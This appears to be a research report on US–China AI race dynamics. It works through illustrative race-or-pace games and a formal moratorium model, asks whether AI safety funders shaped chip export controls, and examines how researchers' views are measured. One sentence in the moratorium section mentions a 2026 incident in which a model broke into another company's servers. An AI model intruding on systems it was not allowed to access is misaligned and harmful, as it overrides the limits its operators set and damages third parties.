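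Carlsmith thinks that he and others who favor restraint have been too reluctant to admit that it could weaken their position against authoritarian states. A slowdown could give China time to catch up, and joint safety reviews could reveal American methods to it. He wonders whether some people avoid the subject because they worry about the harm that thinking in terms of a race with China might do. But he doubts that anyone can safely ignore the possibility of permanent authoritarian rule. He still thinks cooperation between the United States and China is worth trying, and wants governments at least to develop the ability to slow down.

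### An illustration with numbers

A simple game shows how the same reasoning can lead to either a race or a slowdown. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Two equally matched countries each choose to race or to pace. Each country values winning at 100, staying level at 60, and losing at 20. If only one races, it wins and the other loses. If both pace, they stay level. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is also worth 60 on average. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both countries. Its probability is 2% if both pace, and higher if one or both race.

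Suppose that the probability of catastrophe is 2% if neither country races, 10% if one does and 20% if both do. If its rival paces, a country has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 100 by racing, for an expected value of 90, and a 98% chance of an outcome worth 60 by pacing, for an expected value of 58.8. If its rival races, racing is worth 80% of 60, or 48, and pacing is worth 90% of 20, or 18. The table shows the same calculation for two higher levels of risk.

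| Risk with one racer / two racers | If the rival paces | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | Race 90, pace 58.8 | Race 48, pace 18 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 50% / 60% | Race 50, pace 58.8 | Race 24, pace 10 | Do what the rival does |
| 50% / 90% | Race 50, pace 58.8 | Race 6, pace 10 | Pace, whatever the rival does |

At the lowest level of risk, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race, and each gets a payoff of 48, although each would get 58.8 if both paced. Only an agreement that each can enforce would help them, because each would gain by breaking an unenforceable promise.

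At 50% and 60%, the two countries are in Carlsmith's stag hunt, where each one's best choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pace. (In his example, the same two percentages are instead the risk according to which country builds first.) A country should pace if it thinks its rival is at least 61% likely to pace too. Verification could therefore change the outcome by making each country confident enough that the other is pacing, even if no one's values or fears change.

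At 50% and 90%, a second racer adds so much danger that a country is better off pacing even if its rival races. Carlsmith also allows for this case, which could arise if the two projects might fail independently, so that each adds to the risk from the other.

In the game, one sceptical government can be enough to start a race that the other dreads. A government that sees no danger in AI values a shared race and a shared slowdown equally, at 60, so it gains nothing from a treaty, and it would get the full 100 by racing against a pacing rival. If the other government believes in the 50% and 60% risks, it will see that its rival is going to race and will race too, because racing is then worth 24 to it and pacing only 10.

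### What if losing is no better than catastrophe?

The value of 20 for losing means that life after a rival's victory would be bad but much better than extinction. Many people who worry about China would not accept that. If a country instead values losing at 0, the same as a catastrophe, a shared race is worth only 50 before allowing for risk, since each country has an even chance of 100 or 0.

In the most dangerous case, with risks of 50% and 90%, a country whose rival races now gets 5 from racing and 0 from pacing. Pacing was previously the better choice whatever the rival did, but now it is better only if the rival also paces. A higher risk would not change this unless disaster were certain, because a country that paces while its rival races gets 0 at any level of risk. Both countries could still choose to pace, since 58.8 is better than 50, but each would now have to trust the other to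 do the same.

A country that dislikes losing also has to be more confident that its rival will pace. At risks of 50% and 60%, it has to be 69% sure, rather than 61%.

Estimates of risk and dislike of a rival's victory are therefore separate inputs to the decision. Two people who both see a 90% chance that a shared race ends in catastrophe can disagree about whether to join it, if only one of them thinks a world led by Beijing would be tolerable. In this example, the decision changes when losing is worth about 11. Alignment researchers have some expertise in judging the risk from the technology, but dislike of a rival's victory rests on a judgement about how a victorious China would behave, and people in the AI industry often admit that they are not experts on China.

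A very strong dislike of losing can make people accept extraordinary risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Hendrycks and his co-authors about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They feared that officials who reasoned this way about AI might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control.

The value of winning is also open to dispute. Amadori and colleagues point out that whoever controlled a superintelligence could overthrow the government of the country that built it, or ignore its courts and voters. For citizens who expect this, an American victory is worth much less than 100. If it were worth less than about 65, racing against a pacing rival would not be worthwhile even if the risk of catastrophe were only 10%.

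### A formal model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops a more detailed game to test the claim that a moratorium on superintelligence must be against a country's interests. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which hosts the Statement on Superintelligence.

Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence. If a state that paused wins, there is none. The authors based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in the largest of which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They measure everything against a safe win, which is worth 1:

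- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, can be greater than 1, because extinction could be far worse than victory is good. Both states pay it.
- The capability gap determines how likely the leading state is to win if both make the same choice.
- The uncertainty, σ, makes the result less predictable and reduces the speed that a state gains by neglecting safety.

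If s is a state's own level of safety (1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races) and r is its rival's, its expected payoff is:

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Four situations can result. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause. In "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" they again face a stag hunt. In "Subversion" the leading state pauses out of caution and the other races, hoping to overtake it.

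For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds for C:

| Assumptions | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

In the first case, a state would pause alone only if catastrophe were at least about nine times as bad as victory is good. If catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, whether the state pauses depends on how much it trusts its rival. As in the simpler game, fear of catastrophe and fear of losing are separate factors, and they have opposite effects on whether a state pauses.

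The model partly supports Aschenbrenner's belief that a lead helps with safety. Suppose one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice, and the first row's other assumptions still hold. Both states then pause once C passes 3.6, compared with 8.9 when they are evenly matched. But if C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, as opponents of a unilateral American slowdown fear China would.

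Roussel and colleagues show that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, and anyone who says that self-interest always favours racing has to dispute their numbers. But the "pause" in their equations is milder than a moratorium. After both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk of catastrophe, so the states are choosing between a careless race and a perfectly safe one. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the model someone always builds it.

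The model also ties speed to danger, since a state can go faster only by giving up safety. If the risk from racing rises from 15% to 50%, the racer also becomes much faster, and the threshold for pausing alone jumps from 8.9 to about 73. In this model, a more dangerous race makes pausing easier when the rival pauses too, but much harder when it doesn't.

The paper also concludes, more hopefully, that a moratorium may be closer than people assume because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. As evidence, it cites the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order and the creation of AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and the order is no longer in force. The conclusion also depends on the other inputs staying the same. Aschenbrenner objected to a treaty on the grounds that they would change, because whatever convinces a government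 that superintelligence is dangerous will also convince it that superintelligence is worth having. If he is right, C and W rise together. The incidents of summer 2026 could have made a government more afraid of superintelligence or more eager to have it, since a model that breaks into another company's servers is evidence of both danger and power.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. The states in their model choose only once, share the same view of the risk, and each act as a single decision-maker, whereas an American president has to think about the next election. They expect more competitors would make a pause harder. They also accept that self-interest is not enough without a way to verify an agreement.

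### Is there a race to join?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue against racing without using a formal model. They warn that the United States could lose the race or provoke a war, and that the race could lead either country, or both, to lose control of AI. Dung also co-wrote the moratorium paper, so the two papers are not wholly independent.

The two simpler choices in the games leave out war. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make war more likely in several ways. Governments would hand more military decisions to machines, leaving less time to think in a crisis. AI is much harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength. A country that expected its rival to pull ahead permanently might also strike first, perhaps over Taiwan and its chip industry. They admit this last danger is uncertain, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as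 science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and an intelligence explosion in a rival's laboratories could look more threatening than those missiles did.

They raise three objections to Aschenbrenner's argument. First, he assumed that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing at an acceptable cost. Second, he assumed that Washington would use its victory to set up a safety regime, although the Trump administration has shown little interest in alignment. Third, he feared a permanent dictatorship in China without explaining what would prevent one in an America that held a monopoly on superintelligence. The first objection is the most damaging, because Aschenbrenner himself expected strong incentives for a first strike.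 The objections show that trying to win is riskier, and winning less valuable, than he supposed, but they don't show that losing to China would be acceptable.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that people and organisations linked to the United States have created and promoted nearly all of the narrative about such a race. Some of these promoters believe the narrative, while others gain from it. If this is right, an American government that races because it expects China to race could cause the race it fears, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt.

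The claim has become harder to defend because leaders of several Chinese companies described self-improving AI as the next step during 2026. But these companies' ambitions are not a state programme, and American policy has not been consistent with an all-out race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government repeatedly loosened its export controls, even allowing Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The government tightened the controls again in November, a month after their paper appeared.

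They think better algorithms would eventually undermine a moratorium by letting people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so they propose something more modest. They want the United States to invest in alignment research, share the results with China and bring Chinese experts into international forums on AI safety. No country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away solutions, as the United States once did with safety devices for nuclear weapons. This would not require the United States to trust China, and it would help even if both countries kept racing.

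The simple game suggests that sharing alignment research, though still worthwhile, could make an agreement to slow down harder to keep. Suppose the research cut the risks of racing from 50% and 60% to 10% and 20%. Two countries that were going to race anyway would be twice as well off, with 48 each instead of 24. But two countries that had trusted each other enough to pace, and were getting 58.8 each, would now be in a prisoner's dilemma, because safer racing would tempt each of them to race.

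## Has the AI safety community pushed the United States towards confrontation with China?

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Critics argue that people worried about superintelligence were behind the decision, and that they have helped turn American policy against China more generally. The critics are partly right. A think tank that owed its existence to a leading funder of AI safety work employed several advocates of chip controls, and some of them then took government jobs where they could help introduce the controls. But technology and defence companies were promoting the idea of an AI race with China before that think tank opened, and they have had more influence on policy under Trump.

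### The charge

Jacob Davis argued in the socialist magazine Jacobin that effective altruism, a movement focused on how to do the most good, had helped push the United States towards confrontation with China. The movement has supplied much of the AI safety community's money. In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), Davis wrote that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, had been "key players" in the decision to impose chip controls. In *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (February 2024), he wrote that a think tank at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), appeared to have "carefully directed" the controls. CSET received its founding grant on the advice of Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

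He relied on what people at CSET had published and the jobs they later held. Jason Matheny, who led CSET when it opened, urged Congress in September 2020 to support multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment, then worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022. Saif Khan, a CSET researcher, told the Senate in March 2021 that the United States should control chip exports so that democracies would lead. He joined the National Security Council the following month.

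Davis (2025), in *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, added that these advisers had faced no consequences for a mistake. He argued that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient algorithms, and that DeepSeek's R1 model showed how well this had worked. Nvidia's shareholders lost money within days of its release, while Khan and several colleagues kept senior posts in the Commerce Department. Davis may be right about the algorithms, but DeepSeek's chief executive had described the chip bans as his main problem, so the controls could have slowed Chinese developers even if they also made them more inventive.

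Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, puts more of the blame on companies. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI used the same fear to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large contracts.

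Effective altruists first appear in Transformer's account during the Biden administration. The account describes a cluster of people and institutions that "appear to have shaped the administration's thinking", including CSET, RAND and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

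Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Transformer discloses this, and its account is harder to dismiss as an attack by outsiders because it is willing to discuss the foundation's role. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. Rendall and colleagues rely on the same paper, so their account of the race narrative does not independently support Transformer's.

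### The call for a Manhattan Project

Many people in the AI safety community began to worry about their own influence in November 2024. On 19 November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on what trade with China means for national security. Its 12 members approved the report unanimously and listed this recommendation first. They suggested two measures, neither of which concerned safety: multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a defence rating that would give the project national priority over other orders.

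One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that he had looked for evidence of this and found none. The commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages recommending that America race to build it.

He also found basic mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. Their definition of AGI required it both to be "as good as or better than" people and to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which left the goal of the proposed project unclear. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American hawks warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out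 to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

Lovely cited a 2017 government plan as evidence of China's actual aims. The plan set targets for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which he thought looked like ordinary industrial policy. A reader objected that a public document from 2017 revealed almost nothing about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and that the commissioners could be right that AGI mattered even if they muddled product names. Lovely conceded that the 2017 plan was not the best guide, but argued that if a commission with these resources had found no evidence that China was racing, that was fairly convincing evidence that it wasn't.

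The commission also received classified briefings and could put what it learned in a classified annex, which weakens Lovely's inference. He is still right on the narrower point that a commission asking for a national project on this scale should give the public some reason to believe that the rival project exists.

Later evidence mostly supports Lovely's view of the Chinese state. Transformer notes that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state programme would need. China's five-year plan of March 2026 does mention exploring "development paths" for general AI, but does not commit to one.

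The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised a different problem in a reply that Lovely reprinted. Gwern argued that if America reached AGI a year before China, China would then know it was possible and start racing in earnest. Gwern asked whether the United States would use its year to sabotage Chinese laboratories, bomb them, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy the economic growth. The commission did not answer this question in its recommendation, and without an answer it is hard to say what the race would be for.

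### What did members of the community believe?

The commission's report set off an argument on the EA Forum, the main online discussion site for effective altruists. One commenter wrote that they had spent the day in tears over it and asked how the community could have done "something so terrible". Others denied that the community was responsible. They argued that a commission that had listened to the central view among effective altruists would have worried far more about misaligned AI and would never have recommended an arms race. They said the commission had, at most, picked out the parts it wanted to hear.

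A more critical commenter replied that the central view was not so clear. He had heard that many policy specialists close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, and that some of their leaders broadly agreed with what Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote about China in *Situational Awareness*. He stressed that this was rumour and gave it a 50% chance of being true. He was 80% confident that Anthropic had historically justified its work on more capable models partly by the need to beat China.

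Another participant remembered "we need to beat China" arguments being much more common two to four years earlier, and thought they were the mainstream position just before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Someone else remembered the opposite, perhaps because they had spent more time with people who expected AI to kill everyone no matter who built it. These people tended to follow Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared the race to a fight over which monkey gets to eat the poisoned banana first.

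These are recollections, and nobody polled the community about China at the time, but one document from the period gives some support to the first of them. In August 2022 Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular in the community, discussed why AI safety advocates did not campaign against AI companies. It called China "the biggest problem" with using American regulation to slow AI down, and asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. A politician could easily have concluded from this that America had to win. Yet the post also treated an agreement with China as possible, and conceded that it might be easier than solving alignment. One blog post can show that the argument was respectable in the community, but not that most members accepted it.

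Several people in the discussion thought the division was between those who worked on policy and everyone else. One suspected that specialists became more hawkish after moving to Washington, where saying that AI will be immensely powerful but that there is no hurry to beat China can lose people influence. This is plausible. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. An adviser who wanted to keep their influence might learn to avoid the subject, or come to share their colleagues' views.

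The same commenter suggested that many of these specialists considered an AI built to serve China's values about as bad as one that escaped human control. He thought they were wrong, since China's values presumably include "humans existing and having mostly good experiences". If he described them accurately, these specialists could share the rest of the community's fear of losing control of AI and still disagree about whether to race China.

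The argument also depended on who belongs to the community. Davis counted Schmidt as a longtermist because Schmidt had warned about existential risk and funded related work. Some effective altruists replied that he had never endorsed longtermism and saw AI much as earlier strategists saw the atomic bomb, as a dangerous weapon that America should have first. The community includes many hawks if it covers everyone who takes superintelligence seriously, and far fewer if it covers only people who put loss of control first. But the narrower definition settles much of the question in advance by excluding many hawks.

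### What did the organisations it funded advise?

More documents are available on the think tanks. Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million for CSET in January 2019 and almost $47 million more in two grants in 2021. Its reasons, published in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, were close to the opposite of what Davis suspected. The foundation thought national security officials were often "overly focused on technological superiority", and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more likely. It hoped better advice would make officials more careful.

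Open Philanthropy also listed the risks that CSET's work might be premature, that it might draw regulators to AI too early, and that Matheny might leave. It did not list the possibility that a think tank on AI and national security would encourage competition with China. The grant therefore shows that the foundation did not set out to start a race, but it may not have considered how its money could contribute to one.

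A defender of CSET on the EA Forum remembered it as "very anti-escalatory". The defender said that its early research showed Chinese AI was less advanced than many in Washington believed, and that effective altruists supported the work partly because false fears were making an arms race more likely. Others especially credited Helen Toner, a founding staff member who had studied China's AI industry in Beijing and later wrote that fears of it were exaggerated.

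Some people remember CSET as a moderating influence and others blame it for the chip controls, and both could be right. Evidence that China is behind and depends on foreign chips answers the claim that China is about to win, but it also shows where controls would hurt most. In his Senate testimony, Khan asked for tight controls on exports to human rights abusers such as China, but he also wanted the United States to find ways to work with China "to build confidence and avoid races to the bottom".

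The defender conceded that CSET's work on export controls was less clearly anti-escalatory than the rest, but pointed out that controls could slow China without speeding up America. That matters to anyone who mainly fears fast progress, because slowing one competitor leaves more time for safety work. It would matter less to officials in Beijing, who see the controls as an attempt to suppress Chinese companies, whatever the motive.

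CSET's analysts did not all take the same position. In December 2024 one of them, Jack Corrigan, warned federal agencies against relying entirely on models that need enormous computing power. Davis calls Corrigan's dissent a late attempt to hedge. *The Limits of the China Chip Ban*, by Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan in *Foreign Affairs*, discussed the 2022 controls, and its title hardly suggests a campaign for them. Two of the 59 witnesses who testified to the commission in 2024 were also from CSET. A forum member who skimmed their testimony found no clear call for a race from either, though the tone seemed vaguely favourable to one.

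RAND's position is harder to determine, because it is a large institute with many sources of money. Matheny became its chief executive after leaving the White House. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (RAND, 2025) lists Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety work, among the philanthropic supporters of RAND's technology and security centre. RAND says that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". But a funder can still have influence without dictating findings, by choosing to support researchers whose views it already knows.

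At least one idea can be traced from RAND to a frontier developer. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei credited a RAND draft for what he called an "entente strategy". Allied countries would build powerful AI quickly, keep the necessary chips from their rivals, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined the democratic side. The strategy is to win first and cooperate afterwards, and it came from RAND, which AI safety donors helped to fund.

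### How much of the policy was their doing?

Nobody has published a document showing that CSET or Open Philanthropy directed the October 2022 controls. Davis inferred that they did from the match between what CSET staff had recommended and what the government did after some of those staff joined it. Journalists have since reported former officials' recollections. According to Transformer, WIRED traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra.

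WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* describes a disagreement inside the government. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, recalled that the White House pushed to restrict more products than his department wanted to. Several former officials thought Chhabra's determination was central to getting the policy through. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". These recollections suggest that the controls would have been narrower or come later with different people in the White House.

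The timing of the controls is also consistent with influence from the AI safety community. They came a month before ChatGPT, when few people in government expected language models to transform national security. Buchanan, by then the White House adviser on AI, mentioned them in a December 2024 interview published by The Cipher Brief (2024) while arguing that the administration had been thinking about AI before ChatGPT. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, interviewer Sebastian Mallaby credited officials with foresight, since belief in scaling laws (the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power) was then mostly confined to AI laboratories. The AI safety community was one of the few other groups that took that prospect seriously.

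But officials also had ordinary reasons for the controls. The published explanation of one of the rules cited China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Kevin Wolf, another CSET figure whom Davis names, ran export policy at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017 and joined CSET only eight months before the controls, so he is very unlikely to have got his views there. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired and on which Matheny served, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Matheny's membership could be read as a sign of effective altruism's influence, but the commission also included the defence and technology industries, which wanted the spending.

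Chip controls also do not rule out cooperation. The Biden administration imposed them and still held the Geneva dialogue with China in 2024. Restricting chips first may have made that dialogue harder, but the community's critics would need evidence of this from the Chinese side, and the clearest example in Transformer's account concerns the Trump administration. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which declared a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

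The Action Plan owed little to the AI safety community. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His colleague David Sacks thought America would win by getting the world to run on American technology, and preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips. Transformer links both men to a circle of investors and companies that includes Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and Peter Thiel.

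Some of the same circle cited competition with China to oppose the safety community's proposals. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety, arguing that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The idea of a race with China was therefore useful both to people who feared superintelligence and to people who thought that fear was nonsense. It would probably have been popular in Washington even if no effective altruists had worked there.

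The community's role in the commission's proposal is the most doubtful. Aschenbrenner, who once helped run a fund for effective altruist causes, had called for something similar five months earlier. Participants in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, an EA Forum thread, drew a connection, and one thought that Ivanka Trump's sharing of his essay may have been more significant. But a forum member who searched the commission's report did not find Aschenbrenner's name. Commissioners could have read him without citing him, or come up with the idea of a Manhattan Project on their own, as Altman had in 2017.

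### Have views changed by 2026?

Judging by their statements over time, people have added to their views more than they have reversed them. Amodei is the clearest case. After advocating the entente strategy in 2024, he warned in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", as reported in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). A year later he called for a slowdown coordinated with China and kept his position on chips. Chhabra has moved from the White House to Anthropic, and in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* he defended the chip controls because hardware would be America's advantage "for the next several years".

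RAND may have moved in a similar way. The RAND strategy that Jack Clark summarised in 2026 combines seeking an advantage over China with work on verification. The entente draft also came from RAND, but possibly from different researchers, so the two documents may show a range of opinion there rather than a change of mind.

Open Philanthropy warned about arms races in 2019, before its critics did. In 2025 it gave RAND another $2.5 million for work on emerging technology, and under its new name it supports the publication that has criticised its role in promoting the narrative of an AI race. None of this amounts to a new position on China. Funders who pay for both hawkish and dovish work may want all sides to be heard or may be undecided.

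Jacobin's emphasis has changed too. *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity*, which it published in August 2026, argues that rivalry with China conveniently shields Silicon Valley from democratic control. The article opens with Aschenbrenner, whose $45 billion hedge fund had just collapsed, but it mainly criticizes the technology industry rather than longtermists.

The best sign of a broader shift is the February 2026 survey in which many AI safety leaders wanted more resources for China-US relations. However, nobody asked a comparable group the same question in 2022, and the answers do not show how many respondents wanted an agreement.

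## How well can these positions be measured and compared?

Evidence on researchers' views of China comes from surveys, petitions, compilations of public statements, and scores that outsiders give to companies. These methods cover different people and tend to be biased in different directions.

| Method | What it records | Whom it misses | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Answers to fixed questions, including from people who never speak publicly | People who do not reply | Depends on recruitment; too much concern if the organisers recruit through the AI safety community |
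| Petition | Decisions to sign a particular text | Opponents, and supporters who did not see it, feared signing or disliked the wording | Too few supporters, and too much apparent agreement among those who signed |
| Compiled statements | What prominent people chose to say in public | Junior staff, people who stay silent and, often, sceptics | Too much concern and too much agreement |
| Company scores | Published documents and known conduct | Individual employees, academics and anything a company keeps secret | Too favourable to companies that publish a lot |

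Polls with identical wording can still be hard to compare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites two polls on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates who were shown the same sentence in 2024. The gap could reflect who was polled, the year or the setting.

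### How much does non-response matter?

In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 524 of 3,030 machine-learning researchers replied, and 68% of those who replied, about 356 people, wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. The true share among all 3,030 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 2,506 others agreed, to 94%, if all of them did.

The usual margin of error for 524 replies is only about 4 percentage points either way, but that figure is valid only if the respondents were a random sample. The range from 12% to 94% allows for any possible answers from non-respondents, so it is far too wide for most purposes. It is more useful to calculate how low support among non-respondents would have to be to eliminate the overall majority, which is below 46%, at least 22 points lower than among respondents.

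Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much researchers publish and how often others cite them. The survey therefore underrepresented industry researchers and the most-cited researchers, who especially interest anyone studying frontier developers. The comparison does not show what those researchers thought about safety.

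Only about 200 people rated the item on competition between the United States and China. The survey assigned items at random, so the small sample makes the result less precise but does not bias it. Splitting the responses by country or employer reduces precision further. A percentage based on 30 people has a margin of error of up to 18 points.

Non-response alone probably does not explain the researchers' low rating of the issue. The average across all 3,030 researchers would match the American public's 2.52 out of 3 only if those who did not reply had rated the issue at about 2.68, and respondents rated most other issues at only about 2.5. The question's wording, which Zhang and colleagues suspected, is a more plausible explanation.

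### What can a petition establish?

About 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. If they all meant it, at least that share of staff supported the request. The true figure could be anything up to 100%, because a petition doesn't record opposition and people who didn't sign may still have supported the request.

Estimating total support requires knowing what share of supporters signed. If one supporter in four signed, 16% of staff agreed with the letter, and if one in 20 signed, 80% agreed. Nobody has measured this share, and it probably differs between companies. Anthropic's staff signed at about five times the rate of Google DeepMind's, but support at the two companies could have been equal if Anthropic's supporters were five times as likely to sign.

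Anthropic employees had reason to be more willing to sign, because their chief executive had signed and the company had endorsed the letter in a statement quoted by thezvi. An employee who agrees with management takes little risk by signing, and one who disagrees may feel some pressure to sign anyway. If anyone signed because of that pressure, even the 4% minimum is slightly too high.

The share of signatories who withhold their names roughly indicates how risky they think signing is. It was 24% on the first day of *Pacing the Frontier*. Engadget reported that more than 450 Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter, which supported Anthropic in its dispute with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and that about half of them stayed anonymous. The letters were about different subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive, but employees seem warier of signing by name when a letter could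 embarrass their employer or anger the government.

The 4% minimum also applies only to the letter's request for tools, not to a slowdown with China.

### How did Wasil and Durgin compile experts' statements?

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries. For China, they first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, which led them to other keywords, such as those for existential risk and alignment. They prioritized government officials and senior figures at universities that advise the government. Durgin translated statements that had no English version. Their American search was similar, but focused on policymakers and testimony to government bodies.

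They printed 27 quotations: 12 from China, seven from the United States and eight from joint statements. They concluded that experts in both countries were worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control.

The compilation shows that prominent people in China as well as the United States have such concerns. It cannot show how common those concerns are, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. A prominent scientist who dismissed these risks would not have appeared. Wasil and Durgin described their method as subjective and not meant to be systematic.

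Some people are counted more than once. Zhang Ya-Qin appears both as a Chinese expert and as a signatory of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which supplied five of the eight joint quotations. Yoshua Bengio works in Canada but is listed under the United States because he testified to the Senate.

The categories also combine different concerns. Two of the seven Chinese quotations under "safety and security" are rules against content that the Communist Party forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. Wasil and Durgin point out this difference between the two countries, but a reader who only counted quotations would treat censorship and loss of control as the same concern.

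The international cooperation category is even less informative about relations between the United States and China. None of its seven quotations, five Chinese and two American, mentions cooperation between the two countries. One American quotation, a summary of a Senate bill, proposes alliances with "like-minded countries", which is closer to a coalition of democracies than to an agreement with Beijing. The Chinese government's quotations call for an institution within the United Nations and for wider access to AI.

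A more reliable compilation would start with a list of people, such as the chief scientist of every frontier developer, and record what each had said about China, noting those who had said nothing. Two readers could then classify the statements independently and report how often they disagreed. The result would still describe only what those people said in public.

### How does the Future of Life Institute score companies?

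The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both what companies say and what they do. Its summer edition grades nine companies, three of them Chinese, on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged those area grades to get each company's overall grade.

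One indicator, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", measures how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders publicly discuss catastrophic risks. "Engagement" here means this public discussion, not contact with China. The institute bases its assessment on blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements.

The indicator is not graded separately. It is one of ten in the area of information sharing, which also include whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its models and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. If an expert weighted all ten equally, talking about extreme risk would account for a tenth of the area's grade and less than 2% of the overall grade.

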